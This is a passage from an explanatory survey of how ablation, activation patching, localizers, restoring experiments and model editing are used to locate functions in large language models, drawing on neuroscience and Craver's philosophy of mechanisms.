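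Punzo and colleagues accept that a backup might still appear with different sentences or a different measure, or might be spread over too many connections for the search to find. Their way of removing connections could also hide a backup. They replace each removed connection's signal with one from the sentence with the opposite answer, so later components receive a clear but wrong signal. A backup that starts working when a signal is missing might therefore stay dormant.

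The removed circuit may also have contained the backups. It was large, containing 7 to 13 per cent of all connections in three of the models, and the search could have included any second route already active in the intact model.

Finally, two routes can share their first step. One of the highest-ranked connections in the study runs from the input to the first MLP layer. If every route to the answer starts there, cutting that connection disables them all. The null result is good evidence that nothing can replace the 20 connections as a group in this test, but it is much weaker evidence about whether later parts of the circuit can replace each other. To test that, researchers would have to leave the first step intact, ablate one later component, and measure whether the effects of the others grow.

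## Dissociation experiments in large language models

Punzo and colleagues asked whether a model has a spare set of parts for one ability. Researchers have also asked whether different abilities use different parts, as neuropsychologists did with patients. The strongest evidence for separate parts comes from Han and colleagues, who reported in August 2026 on ablations in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters.

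### Forty-six tasks in four domains

Brain scans suggest that people use largely separate networks of brain areas for language, for formal reasoning, for reasoning about physical objects and for reasoning about other minds. Han and colleagues assembled tasks for each of these domains. Every problem comes in two versions that differ slightly and have different answers:

| Domain | Tasks | Example | Answers |
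|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | The actresses / The actress | stand / stands |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 132 − 129 = / 130 − 129 = | 3 / 1 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | a rubber duck in a bath / an iron chain in a pool | floats / sinks |
| Social reasoning | 9 | Ali just won / Ali just lost | joyful / sad |

The formal tasks cover arithmetic, logic and short computer programs. Nobody has scanned people doing many of these exact tasks, so their assignment to domains is based on what each brain network generally does. Han and colleagues tested a model only on tasks where it got both versions right in at least 60 per cent of the pairs, compared with 25 per cent expected from guessing.

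### Attribution patching

The experiment concerned neurons in the MLP layers, of which the largest model has about 2.5 million. To measure one neuron's effect exactly, a researcher would replace its activation on one version of a problem with its activation on the other, run the rest of the model and see how far the logit difference moved. Doing this for every neuron would take millions of runs per problem. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once:

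score = (activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the logit difference changes when the neuron's activation changes slightly. A single backward pass calculates it for every neuron. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on "The keys on the table" and 1 on "The key on the table", and its gradient is 0.3. Its score is (5 − 1) × 0.3 = 1.2. A neuron scores 0 if it responds equally to both versions or if its response doesn't affect the answer.

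The estimate is a linear approximation. If activations below 4 made no further difference, the true effect of the swap would be 0.3, a quarter of the estimate. Scores like these can identify promising neurons, but only ablating them can confirm that they matter.

For each task, Han and colleagues added up each neuron's scores and kept the highest-scoring 0.1 per cent of neurons, which came to between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. They calculated the scores at the last position in the prompt, just before the model answers.

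### Damage within and across domains

The overlap between two tasks is the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. It averaged 12.9 per cent for tasks in the same domain and 3.0 per cent for tasks in different domains. With 1,311 neurons on each list, that means about 300 shared neurons within a domain and 76 across domains. Two random lists would share one or two, so even tasks in different domains share far more neurons than expected by chance.

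Han and colleagues then tested each of the 46 tasks while ablating the neurons chosen for each of the other 45 in turn, for a total of 2,070 ordered pairs. To ablate a neuron, they replaced its activation with its activation on the other version of the problem. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 when they didn't.

| Domain | Overlap within / across | Its neurons ablated: fall on its own tasks | Its neurons ablated: fall on other domains | Other domains' neurons ablated: fall on its tasks |
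|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 14.2% / 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Language | 9.9% / 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Physical | 12.7% / 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social | 8.6% / 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

Formal reasoning strongly affects the average of 25.9 because it accounts for 380 of the 580 pairs within a domain. Giving the four domains equal weight lowers the average to 19.1, compared with 2.4 across domains. In each of the six models, the fall within domains was at least six times the fall across domains. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where the differences in the ablation experiment could be due to chance.

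Han and colleagues also asked one of the models about a rubber band left in a hot car. It got the physics right but made grammatical errors when they zeroed its language neurons, and wrote grammatical sentences with wrong conclusions when they zeroed its physical-reasoning neurons. This is a single example, for which they ablated 5 per cent of the neurons to make the effects visible.

### Is there a single shared resource?

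The results cross over, as those of J.J. and P.S. did. Ablating language neurons harms language tasks far more than ablating other domains' neurons does, and the same is true of formal neurons and formal tasks. A single resource shared by both kinds of task can't explain this, provided that the lesions only take something away.

Swapping activations also pushes the model towards the wrong answer. This is one reason to look at mean and zero ablation, which Han and colleagues tried in a model with 32 billion parameters. As with the language neurons, accuracy fell less than it did with swapping, but the pattern was the same. Ablating the formal neurons lowered accuracy on formal tasks by 8.0 points with mean ablation and 6.2 with zero ablation, compared with 32.9 with swapping. Accuracy on other tasks fell by 0.6 points with mean ablation and 0.7 with zero ablation.

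A double dissociation is also weaker evidence that two abilities are separate when the experimenter has chosen the neurons for their effects. If a million neurons each contribute a little to addition and a little to grammar, and the two contributions are unrelated, the thousand that contribute most to addition will contribute only an average amount to grammar, and vice versa. Ablating each group in turn will produce a double dissociation even though the network has no boundary between the two abilities. Bullinaria found that double dissociations tend to vanish in larger networks, but he damaged his networks at random, so his result doesn't show that they would vanish when neurons are chosen for their effects.

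Selection alone cannot explain the harm to tasks that played no part in choosing the neurons. Han and colleagues tested each ablation only on tasks other than the one used to choose its neurons. In the imaginary network, ablating neurons chosen for addition would harm performance on logic no more than on grammar. In the real models, ablating neurons chosen for one task harmed performance on other tasks in the same domain about ten times as much as on tasks in other domains.

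### Could similar tasks explain the transfer?

Many tasks within a domain are similar. Four of the formal tasks are addition and subtraction with two or three numbers, written in digits or words. Three of the eight language tasks test whether a noun agrees with "this" or "these", and seven of the nine physical tasks use the same layout with two worked examples. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) found that different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models. Tasks might therefore share neurons because their prompts are similar, regardless of the reasoning they require.

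Han and colleagues tried to reproduce their four groups from the text of the prompts alone. They scored each grouping on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the four domains and 0 means chance. Grouping tasks by their shared neurons scored 0.78. The best of four measures of similarity in wording or meaning, a program that compares whole sentences, scored 0.39. Tasks in the same domain still tended to have a larger overlap after the researchers controlled for any one of these measures, but the effect was much smaller when they controlled for the sentence program's results than for any of the other three. Similar meaning therefore probably accounts for some but not all of the overlap. This check covered only the overlap between lists of neurons, not the damage from ablating them.

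To check whether the materials or the method created the four groups, they also tested a baseline, GPT-2 small, which can do the language tasks but almost none of the reasoning tasks. Groups created that way should appear in GPT-2 too, but its overlaps separated language from everything else and hardly distinguished the three kinds of reasoning.

GPT-2 failed because it usually preferred the same answer to both versions of a problem, so its failure doesn't rule out that the neurons at the last position merely favour one number over another. Such neurons would matter for addition, for division and for a computer program that prints a number, without doing any of the calculation. They would have little to respond to in a model that ignores the difference between the two versions. Comparing the wording of the prompts doesn't rule this out either, because it leaves out the answers. A fairer test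 would ask for the result of a sum as "yes" or "no" and check whether the same neurons still mattered.

### Grammar against everything else

Smaller studies had found less clear-cut results. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues, 2023) distinguished formal linguistic competence, which is getting the form of language right, from functional competence, which is using language to reason, recall facts or follow a story. (Formal reasoning therefore counts as functional competence.) Hanna and colleagues looked for this division in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. For each of five formal and five functional tasks, they searched for the smallest circuit that reproduced 85 per cent of a model's performance.

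If models had a language network like the one in the brain, the circuits for formal tasks should overlap heavily with each other. The median overlap was 15 per cent between two formal circuits and 11 per cent between a formal and a functional circuit. Circuits for bare sums and for repeating random tokens still overlapped with the formal circuits by 9 per cent on average, so formal and functional circuits don't overlap mainly because the functional tasks are written in sentences.

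Hanna and colleagues also ran each circuit on the other tasks, while the rest of the model received signals from a prompt with a different answer. A circuit scores 1 if it performs the other task as well as the whole model does, and 0 if it contributes nothing. The median score was 0.11 for formal circuits on other formal tasks and 0.14 for functional circuits on other functional tasks. The medians for the mixed pairings were 0.01 and 0.05. By this measure the formal tasks did form a group, although a circuit for one task seldom contributed much to another.

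Part of the disagreement with Han and colleagues may come from how many components each team counted. Hanna and colleagues needed enough of the model to perform the task, while Han and colleagues took only the most influential neurons. When Han and colleagues lengthened their lists from 0.1 to 5 per cent of the neurons, the overlap became 14.1 per cent within domains and 10.2 per cent across them, close to the figures for circuits. (The units differ, since the circuits consist of connections.) In the 32-billion-parameter model, longer lists also made the damage less selective:

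| Neurons ablated | Fall within the domain | Fall in other domains | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 15.0 | 1.2 | 12.9 |
| 0.1% | 18.3 | 2.0 | 9.0 |
| 1% | 29.0 | 6.2 | 4.7 |
| 5% | 43.0 | 16.6 | 2.6 |

The most influential neurons are therefore quite specialised, much more so than the many weaker contributors. An experimenter who reports only the first row will describe the model very differently from one who reports only the last.

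### Active neurons and influential neurons

Researchers can also choose neurons with a localizer, a standard brain-scanning procedure that compares activity in two conditions. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) used one to choose the language neurons that Hanna and colleagues suspected were outliers. In all ten models they lesioned, zeroing the top 1 per cent of units badly damaged language. Asked to continue "The quick brown fox", one model wrote "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool", but it finished the sentence normally when the researchers zeroed random units instead.

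The procedure worked much less well outside language. AlKhamissi and colleagues found specialised units for demanding reasoning in only three of the ten models, and for thinking about other minds in only four. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, then tested sixteen models with up to 90 billion parameters. One localizer compared stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs, and the other compared hard sums with easy ones. Zeroing the selected units did no more damage than zeroing random units. On a set of mathematics problems, zeroing the least active units did the most damage. Zeroing the units chosen for mathematics also impaired reasoning about beliefs more than zeroing the units chosen for beliefs did.

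These failures don't contradict Han and colleagues' results. A localizer finds units that respond differently to two kinds of input, whether or not the model's answer depends on that difference. Attribution patching multiplies the difference by its estimated influence on the answer. Jamaa and colleagues also used only ten stories of each kind, which may have been too few to isolate anything general about beliefs.

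### Comparisons with patients and brain scans

Several teams have asked whether damaged language models fail in the same ways as damaged brains. Roll and colleagues used another language model to score 112,426 texts from their five lesioned models for symptoms of aphasia. Damage to attention and damage to MLP layers produced slightly different mixtures of symptoms. The difference held across model families and when they compared lesions that caused similar total numbers of symptoms.

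The mixtures differed from those in people, however. Of the human texts, most of which were by people with aphasia, 45 per cent had unclear meaning, compared with 14 per cent of the models' texts. Models got stuck in repetition more often than people (43 per cent against 11), perhaps partly because the researchers made them always choose the highest-scoring token. Fifty of the 306 human texts matched a classical type of aphasia, but none of the 255 model texts did, although two earlier studies had reported that lesioned models reproduce such types. Roll and colleagues found some resemblances when they looked for them, but the differences were much larger.

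Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, tried to match a language model's errors to locations in the brain. They first used data from stroke patients to predict where a lesion lies from the kinds of error a patient makes. They then added random noise to single layers of a model with 13 billion parameters, gave it the patients' tests, and used the same method to predict a lesion from its errors. In 67 per cent of the picture-naming conditions and 68 per cent of the sentence-completion conditions, the predicted lesion resembled the real lesions of the five patients with the most similar errors more than those of random patients. The average gain in correlation was small, at 0.013 for naming and 0.071 for sentences.

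This comparison can't show that a layer of the model corresponds to a brain region, because the lesion is predicted only from the proportions of each kind of error. Any system that made errors in human-like proportions would get a human-like predicted lesion, even a program that picked its errors from a list. Fridriksson and colleagues also say that a match does not imply the same mechanism.

Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, lesioned language models to study what lets them predict brain activity. They had brain scans of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in English, Chinese or French. In six models, they zeroed a small set of weights that mattered for all three languages, and the correlation between predicted and measured brain activity fell by 60 per cent. But in one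 of the models the same lesion raised perplexity from 6.75 to about 3.8 million, so it could no longer predict text. A model that damaged would probably predict brain activity badly whichever weights the researchers had removed. Cui and colleagues acknowledge the problem and propose comparing lesions that impair the model's language ability equally.

Their other result is better supported. Zeroing weights that mattered mainly for one language left the models working but made them worse at predicting brain activity, especially in native speakers of that language. The English lesion also affected predictions for French speakers more than for Chinese speakers, and the French lesion affected predictions for English speakers more than for Chinese speakers.

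### What "location" means in these models

The neurons that Han and colleagues identified do not form regions. All four domains have most of their neurons in the same middle and later layers, and only the language neurons are also common in early layers. A neuron's position within an MLP layer does not affect what the model computes, provided its connections move with it. A lesion that damaged neighbouring neurons, as a stroke damages neighbouring tissue, therefore could not separate these four sets.

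A scattered set of neurons can still be an identifiable part of a system if a researcher can specify it without looking at the tasks later used to test it. Han and colleagues' lists meet this condition, but they have no natural cutoff. In the table of larger lesions, selectivity declines steadily as the list grows, and no size marks the end of a domain's neurons.

### Shared parts that the experiment would miss

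This experiment's design keeps it from detecting some shared components. A neuron that is equally active on both versions of every problem scores 0, however much the model needs it, so it is left off every list. Swapping its activation between the two versions would also change nothing. Hanna and colleagues found signs of such shared components in their smaller models, where every MLP layer belonged to every circuit. Han and colleagues also scored neurons only at the last position, so they would miss any that help in all four domains by interpreting earlier words.

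Compensation could hide further overlap between functions. Suppose physical reasoning uses some of the language neurons, but other neurons can make up for their loss. Ablating the language neurons would then leave physical reasoning almost intact, and the experimenter would count the two functions as separate. Attribution patching would also miss the compensating neurons if they are inactive on both versions of a problem in the intact model, because neurons whose activations don't differ score 0. In a model with 7 billion parameters, Roll and colleagues found that damaging one layer produced no detectable symptoms, but damaging several layers together did. Compensation could explain this result, but so could ordinary accumulation of damage.

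Accuracy can also miss a partial loss. If an ablation cuts the correct answer's lead from 3 to 1, the model still answers correctly and its accuracy doesn't fall. Small effects across domains are therefore weaker evidence than large effects within them. Compensation can make a shared neuron look irrelevant to a second domain, but it can't explain why ablating neurons chosen for one task damages other tasks in the same domain. Researchers could look for hidden sharing with conditional co-ablation, using the language neurons as the primary set and physical reasoning as the test.

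### Does a specific effect localize a function?

Han and colleagues' results are good evidence that some neurons matter much more to one domain than to others, but weaker evidence that a domain needs those neurons. In the 32-billion-parameter model, zeroing the neurons chosen for one social task lowered accuracy on the other social tasks by only 1.5 points.

Whether the ablated neurons perform a function depends on how one describes the function. Language shows the sharpest dissociation of the four domains, with scores falling 20.4 points on language tasks and 0.5 points on other tasks. But five of the eight language tasks depend on the difference between singular and plural. If the neurons respond only to that difference, ablating them would impair all five tasks without affecting arithmetic, and "grammatical number" would describe their function better than "language".

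## What evidence must be added to ablation

Suppose ablating a group of neurons makes a model write "The keys on the cabinet is". The neurons affect subject-verb agreement, but the error alone doesn't show that they carry out any step of it. The philosopher Carl Craver has tried to work out which other experiments would show that a part belongs to the mechanism behind a behaviour.

### Changing the part and engaging the behaviour

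In his 2007 book *Explaining the Brain*, Craver proposed a criterion called mutual manipulability. A part belongs to the mechanism for a behaviour if changing what the part does changes the behaviour, and engaging the behaviour changes what the part does. Ablation can provide evidence only for the first condition. An experimenter has to start the behaviour and record from the part to test the second.

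Craver (2002), in *Interlevel Experiments and Multilevel Mechanisms in the Neuroscience of Memory*, had already described how such experiments support each other, using research on how rats and mice find their way:

- **Recording.** In 1971 O'Keefe and Dostrovsky recorded from the hippocampus of rats in a maze. Some cells fired in bursts whenever the rat entered a particular place facing a particular way. This firing might have been a by-product of whatever really guided the rat.
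- **Removing.** In 1996 several laboratories reported on mice that lacked the gene for one receptor in part of the hippocampus. Connections between cells there no longer grew stronger with use, the cells' preferred places became larger and blurrier, and the mice had difficulty learning where a platform lay hidden under water. But losing the gene might have harmed the cells in some unrelated way.
- **Stimulating.** In 1999 researchers gave adult mice more of the form of the receptor that is common in young mice. These mice learned faster and remembered for longer.

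Craver argues that the last result helps answer both doubts, because boosting a by-product should not improve memory and accidental damage rarely improves anything.

The second half of Craver's 2007 criterion required an experimenter to change the behaviour without changing the part by a separate route. Critics objected that this made no sense as written, because a behaviour consists of what its parts do, so whatever changes the behaviour must also change some of its parts directly.

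Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, replied by treating a behaviour as a process with a start and a finish, much as Harinen (2014) had in *Mutual Manipulability and Causal Inbetweenness*. If someone taps a roundworm on the head, it backs away. A touch neuron belongs to the mechanism if four things are true:

1. Silencing the neuron stops a tapped worm from backing away.
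2. Making the neuron fire causes an untapped worm to back away.
3. The neuron fires when a tap makes the worm back away.
4. The neuron's activity is of the same kind, and in an overlapping range, in all these experiments.

The fourth condition excludes effects that never occur naturally. For example, extreme stimulation can kill the neuron, but brushing the worm's head with a hair never makes the neuron fire that hard.

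*Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* (Baumgartner and Casini, 2025) argues that this version only concerns what lies on the causal path between an input and an output. *Rethinking interlevel experiments* makes a similar criticism. The criticism matters to philosophers who wanted a special relation between wholes and parts, but much less to experimenters, who already have methods for tracing causal paths.

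### Two kidneys

A more practical problem is that other parts can compensate for the one removed. Either kidney can keep the blood at the right concentration on its own, so removing one usually makes no measurable difference. Someone relying on ablation alone could wrongly conclude that the removed kidney had not been doing any of the work.

Craver and colleagues accept this. They say that passing all the tests is enough to show that a part belongs to a mechanism, but a part that fails one may still belong. Baumgartner and Casini reply that the criterion can then never exclude anything, although Craver had used the earlier version to exclude the blood-flow changes seen in brain scans from the mechanism for a mental task. He argued that people could still do the task if the increase in blood flow were prevented. The same reasoning would exclude each kidney from the mechanism that regulates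 the blood.

Baumgartner and Casini suggest blocking the other path and testing again. An experimenter could stop one kidney from responding, vary how much the person drinks, and see whether the other kidney still adjusts the blood. Like joint ablation, this works only if the experimenter knows what to block.

In their own theory, a part belongs to the mechanism if it is in at least one set of parts where nothing can change the behaviour without changing at least one member. The set must also be minimal, meaning that removing any member would make this condition false. Both kidneys qualify, though perhaps in different sets. The drawback is that the search never ends, because somebody may still discover a way to change the behaviour without changing any member of the set.

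A fully dormant backup is a harder case than a kidney because it does nothing when the intact model performs the task, so it would fail the recording test too. Craver's 2007 criterion applies under the conditions being explained, so the backup can be part of the damaged model's mechanism without being part of the intact model's. A researcher therefore has to say which model the explanation covers.

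A part can also pass every test and still carry nothing from input to output. Baumgartner and Casini invented a system in which this happens because the experimenter runs each test under different background conditions:

| Condition | When the part is on | When the output is on | Test the part passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | always | when the input and the part are both on | silencing |
| 2 | only when stimulated | when the part is on | stimulating |
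| 3 | when the input is on | when the input is on | recording |

In conditions 1 and 2 the part does not respond to the input, and in condition 3 it does not affect the output. A researcher who ablates an attention head on one set of prompts and records from it on another could make the same mistake.

### What a part does and why it is there

"Function" can mean two things, and ablation provides evidence about only one of them, a part's causal role. In 1975 the philosopher Robert Cummins described this kind of function as what a part contributes to some ability of the whole system. Larry Wright had argued in 1973 that a part's function is the effect that explains why the part is there. A heart's thumping sound plays a causal role when a doctor uses it to diagnose an illness, but animals have hearts because hearts pump blood. For other parts, the explanation may be an engineer's design or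 a network's training.

A spare tyre has a designed function, but removing it doesn't affect an ordinary journey because it plays no causal role in one. Some transistors in the 6502 processor had a causal role in starting Donkey Kong, although nobody designed them for that game.

Ablation shows how a system works now without a part. To find out why the part is there, researchers also need evidence about how it developed. For example, McGrath and colleagues showed that compensation can arise in a model trained without dropout. A backup head may have developed because it is useful in some ordinary sentences, and its response to damage may be only a side effect. Researchers could test this by removing such sentences from the training text and checking whether the head still develops.

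### Removing and restoring

Researchers can also do the reverse of an ablation. They disrupt a run so that the model gets the answer wrong, then restore one part's normal activity. If the right answer returns, that activity was sufficient to produce it, given whatever the disruption had left intact.

The two experiments can pick out different parts. Suppose a system has two parts, A and B, and outputs 1 when it works:

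| | Remove A from a normal run | Restore A when A and B are both disrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Either part is enough | stays at 1 | rises from 0 to 1 |
| The system needs both | falls from 1 to 0 | stays at 0 |

In a system that needs both parts, removing A shows that it matters, but restoring A alone does not. The reverse is true in a system where either part is enough. The interaction score is the effect of restoring A minus the effect of removing it. Attribution patching can approximate either experiment, depending on whether the gradient comes from the normal run or the disrupted one.

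In the kitchen with a fuse, a ceiling lamp and a second lamp that comes on when the first fails, neither removing nor restoring one part at a time is enough to identify every part that can help light the room. Removing one part at a time identifies only the fuse, because each lamp can light the room without the other. If all three parts are missing, restoring any one of them leaves the room dark. Restoring a lamp lights the room only if the fuse is still in place, so the result depends on which parts the disruption damaged.

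It helps to test a whole set of parts, or circuit, together. Hanna and colleagues note that ablation shows only which components a model needs, so they also require a circuit to be sufficient. The model should fail without the circuit and succeed with only the circuit intact. But the fuse and the ceiling lamp together would pass both tests, even though that explanation leaves out the second lamp.

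Restoring a part's activity can reveal a role that ablation misses because a backup can do the same job, but it shares other weaknesses with ablation. The restored activity may combine with the disrupted activity around it in ways that never occur normally. Restoring also can't distinguish a part that computes something from one that passes it on. If an engineer plays a recording of a caller's voice into a dead telephone line, the listener hears the message again, even though the line didn't compose it.

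### Where a fact is restored and where it can be edited

If a certain layer stores a fact, changing that layer's weights might seem the best way to change the fact. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues used a restoring experiment to choose which MLP layers to edit, and their edits worked well. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether the two kinds of result agree for individual facts. They used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, and 652 facts that it could complete correctly:

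1. They added random noise to the vectors for a fact's subject. With noise on "The Space Needle", the probability of "Seattle" fell from 0.923 to 0.001.
2. They restored the normal output of five neighbouring MLP layers at one token position and measured how much of the lost probability returned. For each group of layers, they used the position with the largest effect.
3. Separately, they edited one MLP layer of the normal model to make it give a false answer, such as that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden.
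4. They scored each edit by how far it raised the false answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise.

They repeated the edits at nine layers. If facts are easiest to change where they are stored, edits should have worked best at the layers where restoring recovered the most. At layer 6, the usual choice for editing, the correlation between edit success and recovery was slightly negative, at −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero.

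| Information used to predict an edit's score | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Which layer was edited | 94.7% |
| How much restoring that layer recovered | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Part of the reason may be that the editing method scored above 96 per cent on average at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for the restoring results to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variance on average, and the restoring results added at most 3.2 percentage points. They helped most when the goal was to make the model give the right answer despite the noise, a task that closely resembles the restoring experiment.

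Hase and colleagues suggest that a model builds up a fact over many layers, and that a strong edit to one layer can override what the others contribute. They conclude that restoring shows where a model carries a fact, while editing shows where someone can change the model's output about it. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the fact is located in the edited layer, though the result doesn't refute the localization.

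Later work suggests that the location of an edit matters more when the edit has to meet a harder test. In 2024, Phillip Guo and colleagues compared ways of choosing which components to edit when removing or changing facts. Edits to the components that look up a fact held up better when the researchers asked about the fact in a different format or tried to reteach it to the model. The researchers chose those components using an account of the steps by which the model recalls a fact, rather than only measuring how much each component affects the answer.

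### Stimulation that works anywhere

Stimulating a part helps rule out the possibility that ablating it merely caused general damage. But stimulation that produces a behaviour may be adding something the part never normally supplies.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, demonstrated this with truthfulness. They used Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads, and 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Following an earlier study, they trained a simple classifier on each head's output to tell true answers from false ones, and selected the 16 heads with the most accurate classifiers. To each selected head's output, they then added the average difference between its outputs for true and false answers. The model's answers became more truthful and remained informative. The same procedure worked much less well on 16 sets of random heads,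 and often had no noticeable effect.

This is weaker evidence than it looks that the selected heads handle truthfulness, because the selection and the edits both relied on the same recordings. A head with no clear difference between true and false answers would not be selected, and it would also receive a poor edit if it was chosen at random.

Wang and Veitch therefore used training to search for the best possible edit at any set of heads. Edits at random heads now often worked as well as edits at the selected ones, and about as well as adjusting attention weights throughout the model. When they tried 24 random heads one at a time, editing any one of five was just as effective, and the classifier had not been especially accurate on those five. The selected heads kept only a small advantage on multiple-choice questions.

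These results show that controlling a behaviour by editing a component is weak evidence that the function is located there, at least when the experimenter is free to design the signal. A trained edit can make a model answer truthfully by changing a head that normally has nothing to do with truthfulness. Under the matching condition of Craver and colleagues, an edit would be better evidence if it reproduced the activity that the head already has when the model answers truthfully without the edit.

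### Recording from the part

Recording can reveal a redundant part that ablation misses, as long as the part is active. For example, both kidneys respond when a person drinks a lot of water, even though the person could manage with either one alone.

Recording can also correct the opposite error of crediting a part with performing a behaviour when it only makes the behaviour possible. Craver and colleagues give the example of a bicycle's bottom bracket, which holds the axle between the pedals. Nobody can ride the bicycle without the bracket, but pedalling turns the axle and leaves the bracket unchanged. They still count the bracket as part of the mechanism. Baumgartner and Casini don't, because gravity and the friction of the road would then seem to qualify too. On either view, recording can distinguish the bracket from the axle when ablation can't, because removing either part makes the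 bicycle unrideable.

Recording shows what information a part carries, but not whether anything later uses it. Reading its weights doesn't show this either. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, some units whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity had no effect on the intact model's verdict, and others worked against it.

### Predicting an experiment nobody has done

Researchers can test the kind of model Gregory asked for by using it to predict the result of a new intervention, as in the example of the radio with added shielding. This helps them avoid naming a part after the symptom that its loss causes.

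A correct prediction is weaker evidence for a model when other models could easily have made it. The straight lines in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* predicted how later units would respond to new doses, but many smooth curves would have done about as well. The same units also responded when the researchers disturbed the network by an unrelated method that didn't use information about which statements were true, and this result is more informative.

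A failed prediction can improve the model of a mechanism. Three of the paper's four larger networks had two core neurons, which together carried about half of the verdict. If each core neuron affected the later units independently, the effect of weakening both should have equaled the sum of the effects of weakening each alone. At small doses, the joint effect was larger. The paper's explanation is that when only one core neuron is weakened, the other still carries part of the signal.

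If ablating certain neurons makes a model write "The keys on the cabinet is", those neurons might carry the information that the subject is plural, or they might simply make the word "are" more likely. Ablation can't distinguish the two, but a researcher could record the neurons' activity on "The keys on the cabinet" and insert it while the model processes "The dog in the garden". If the neurons carry number, "bark" should now be more likely than "barks". If they only make "are" more likely, the model's choice between those two verbs should stay the same.
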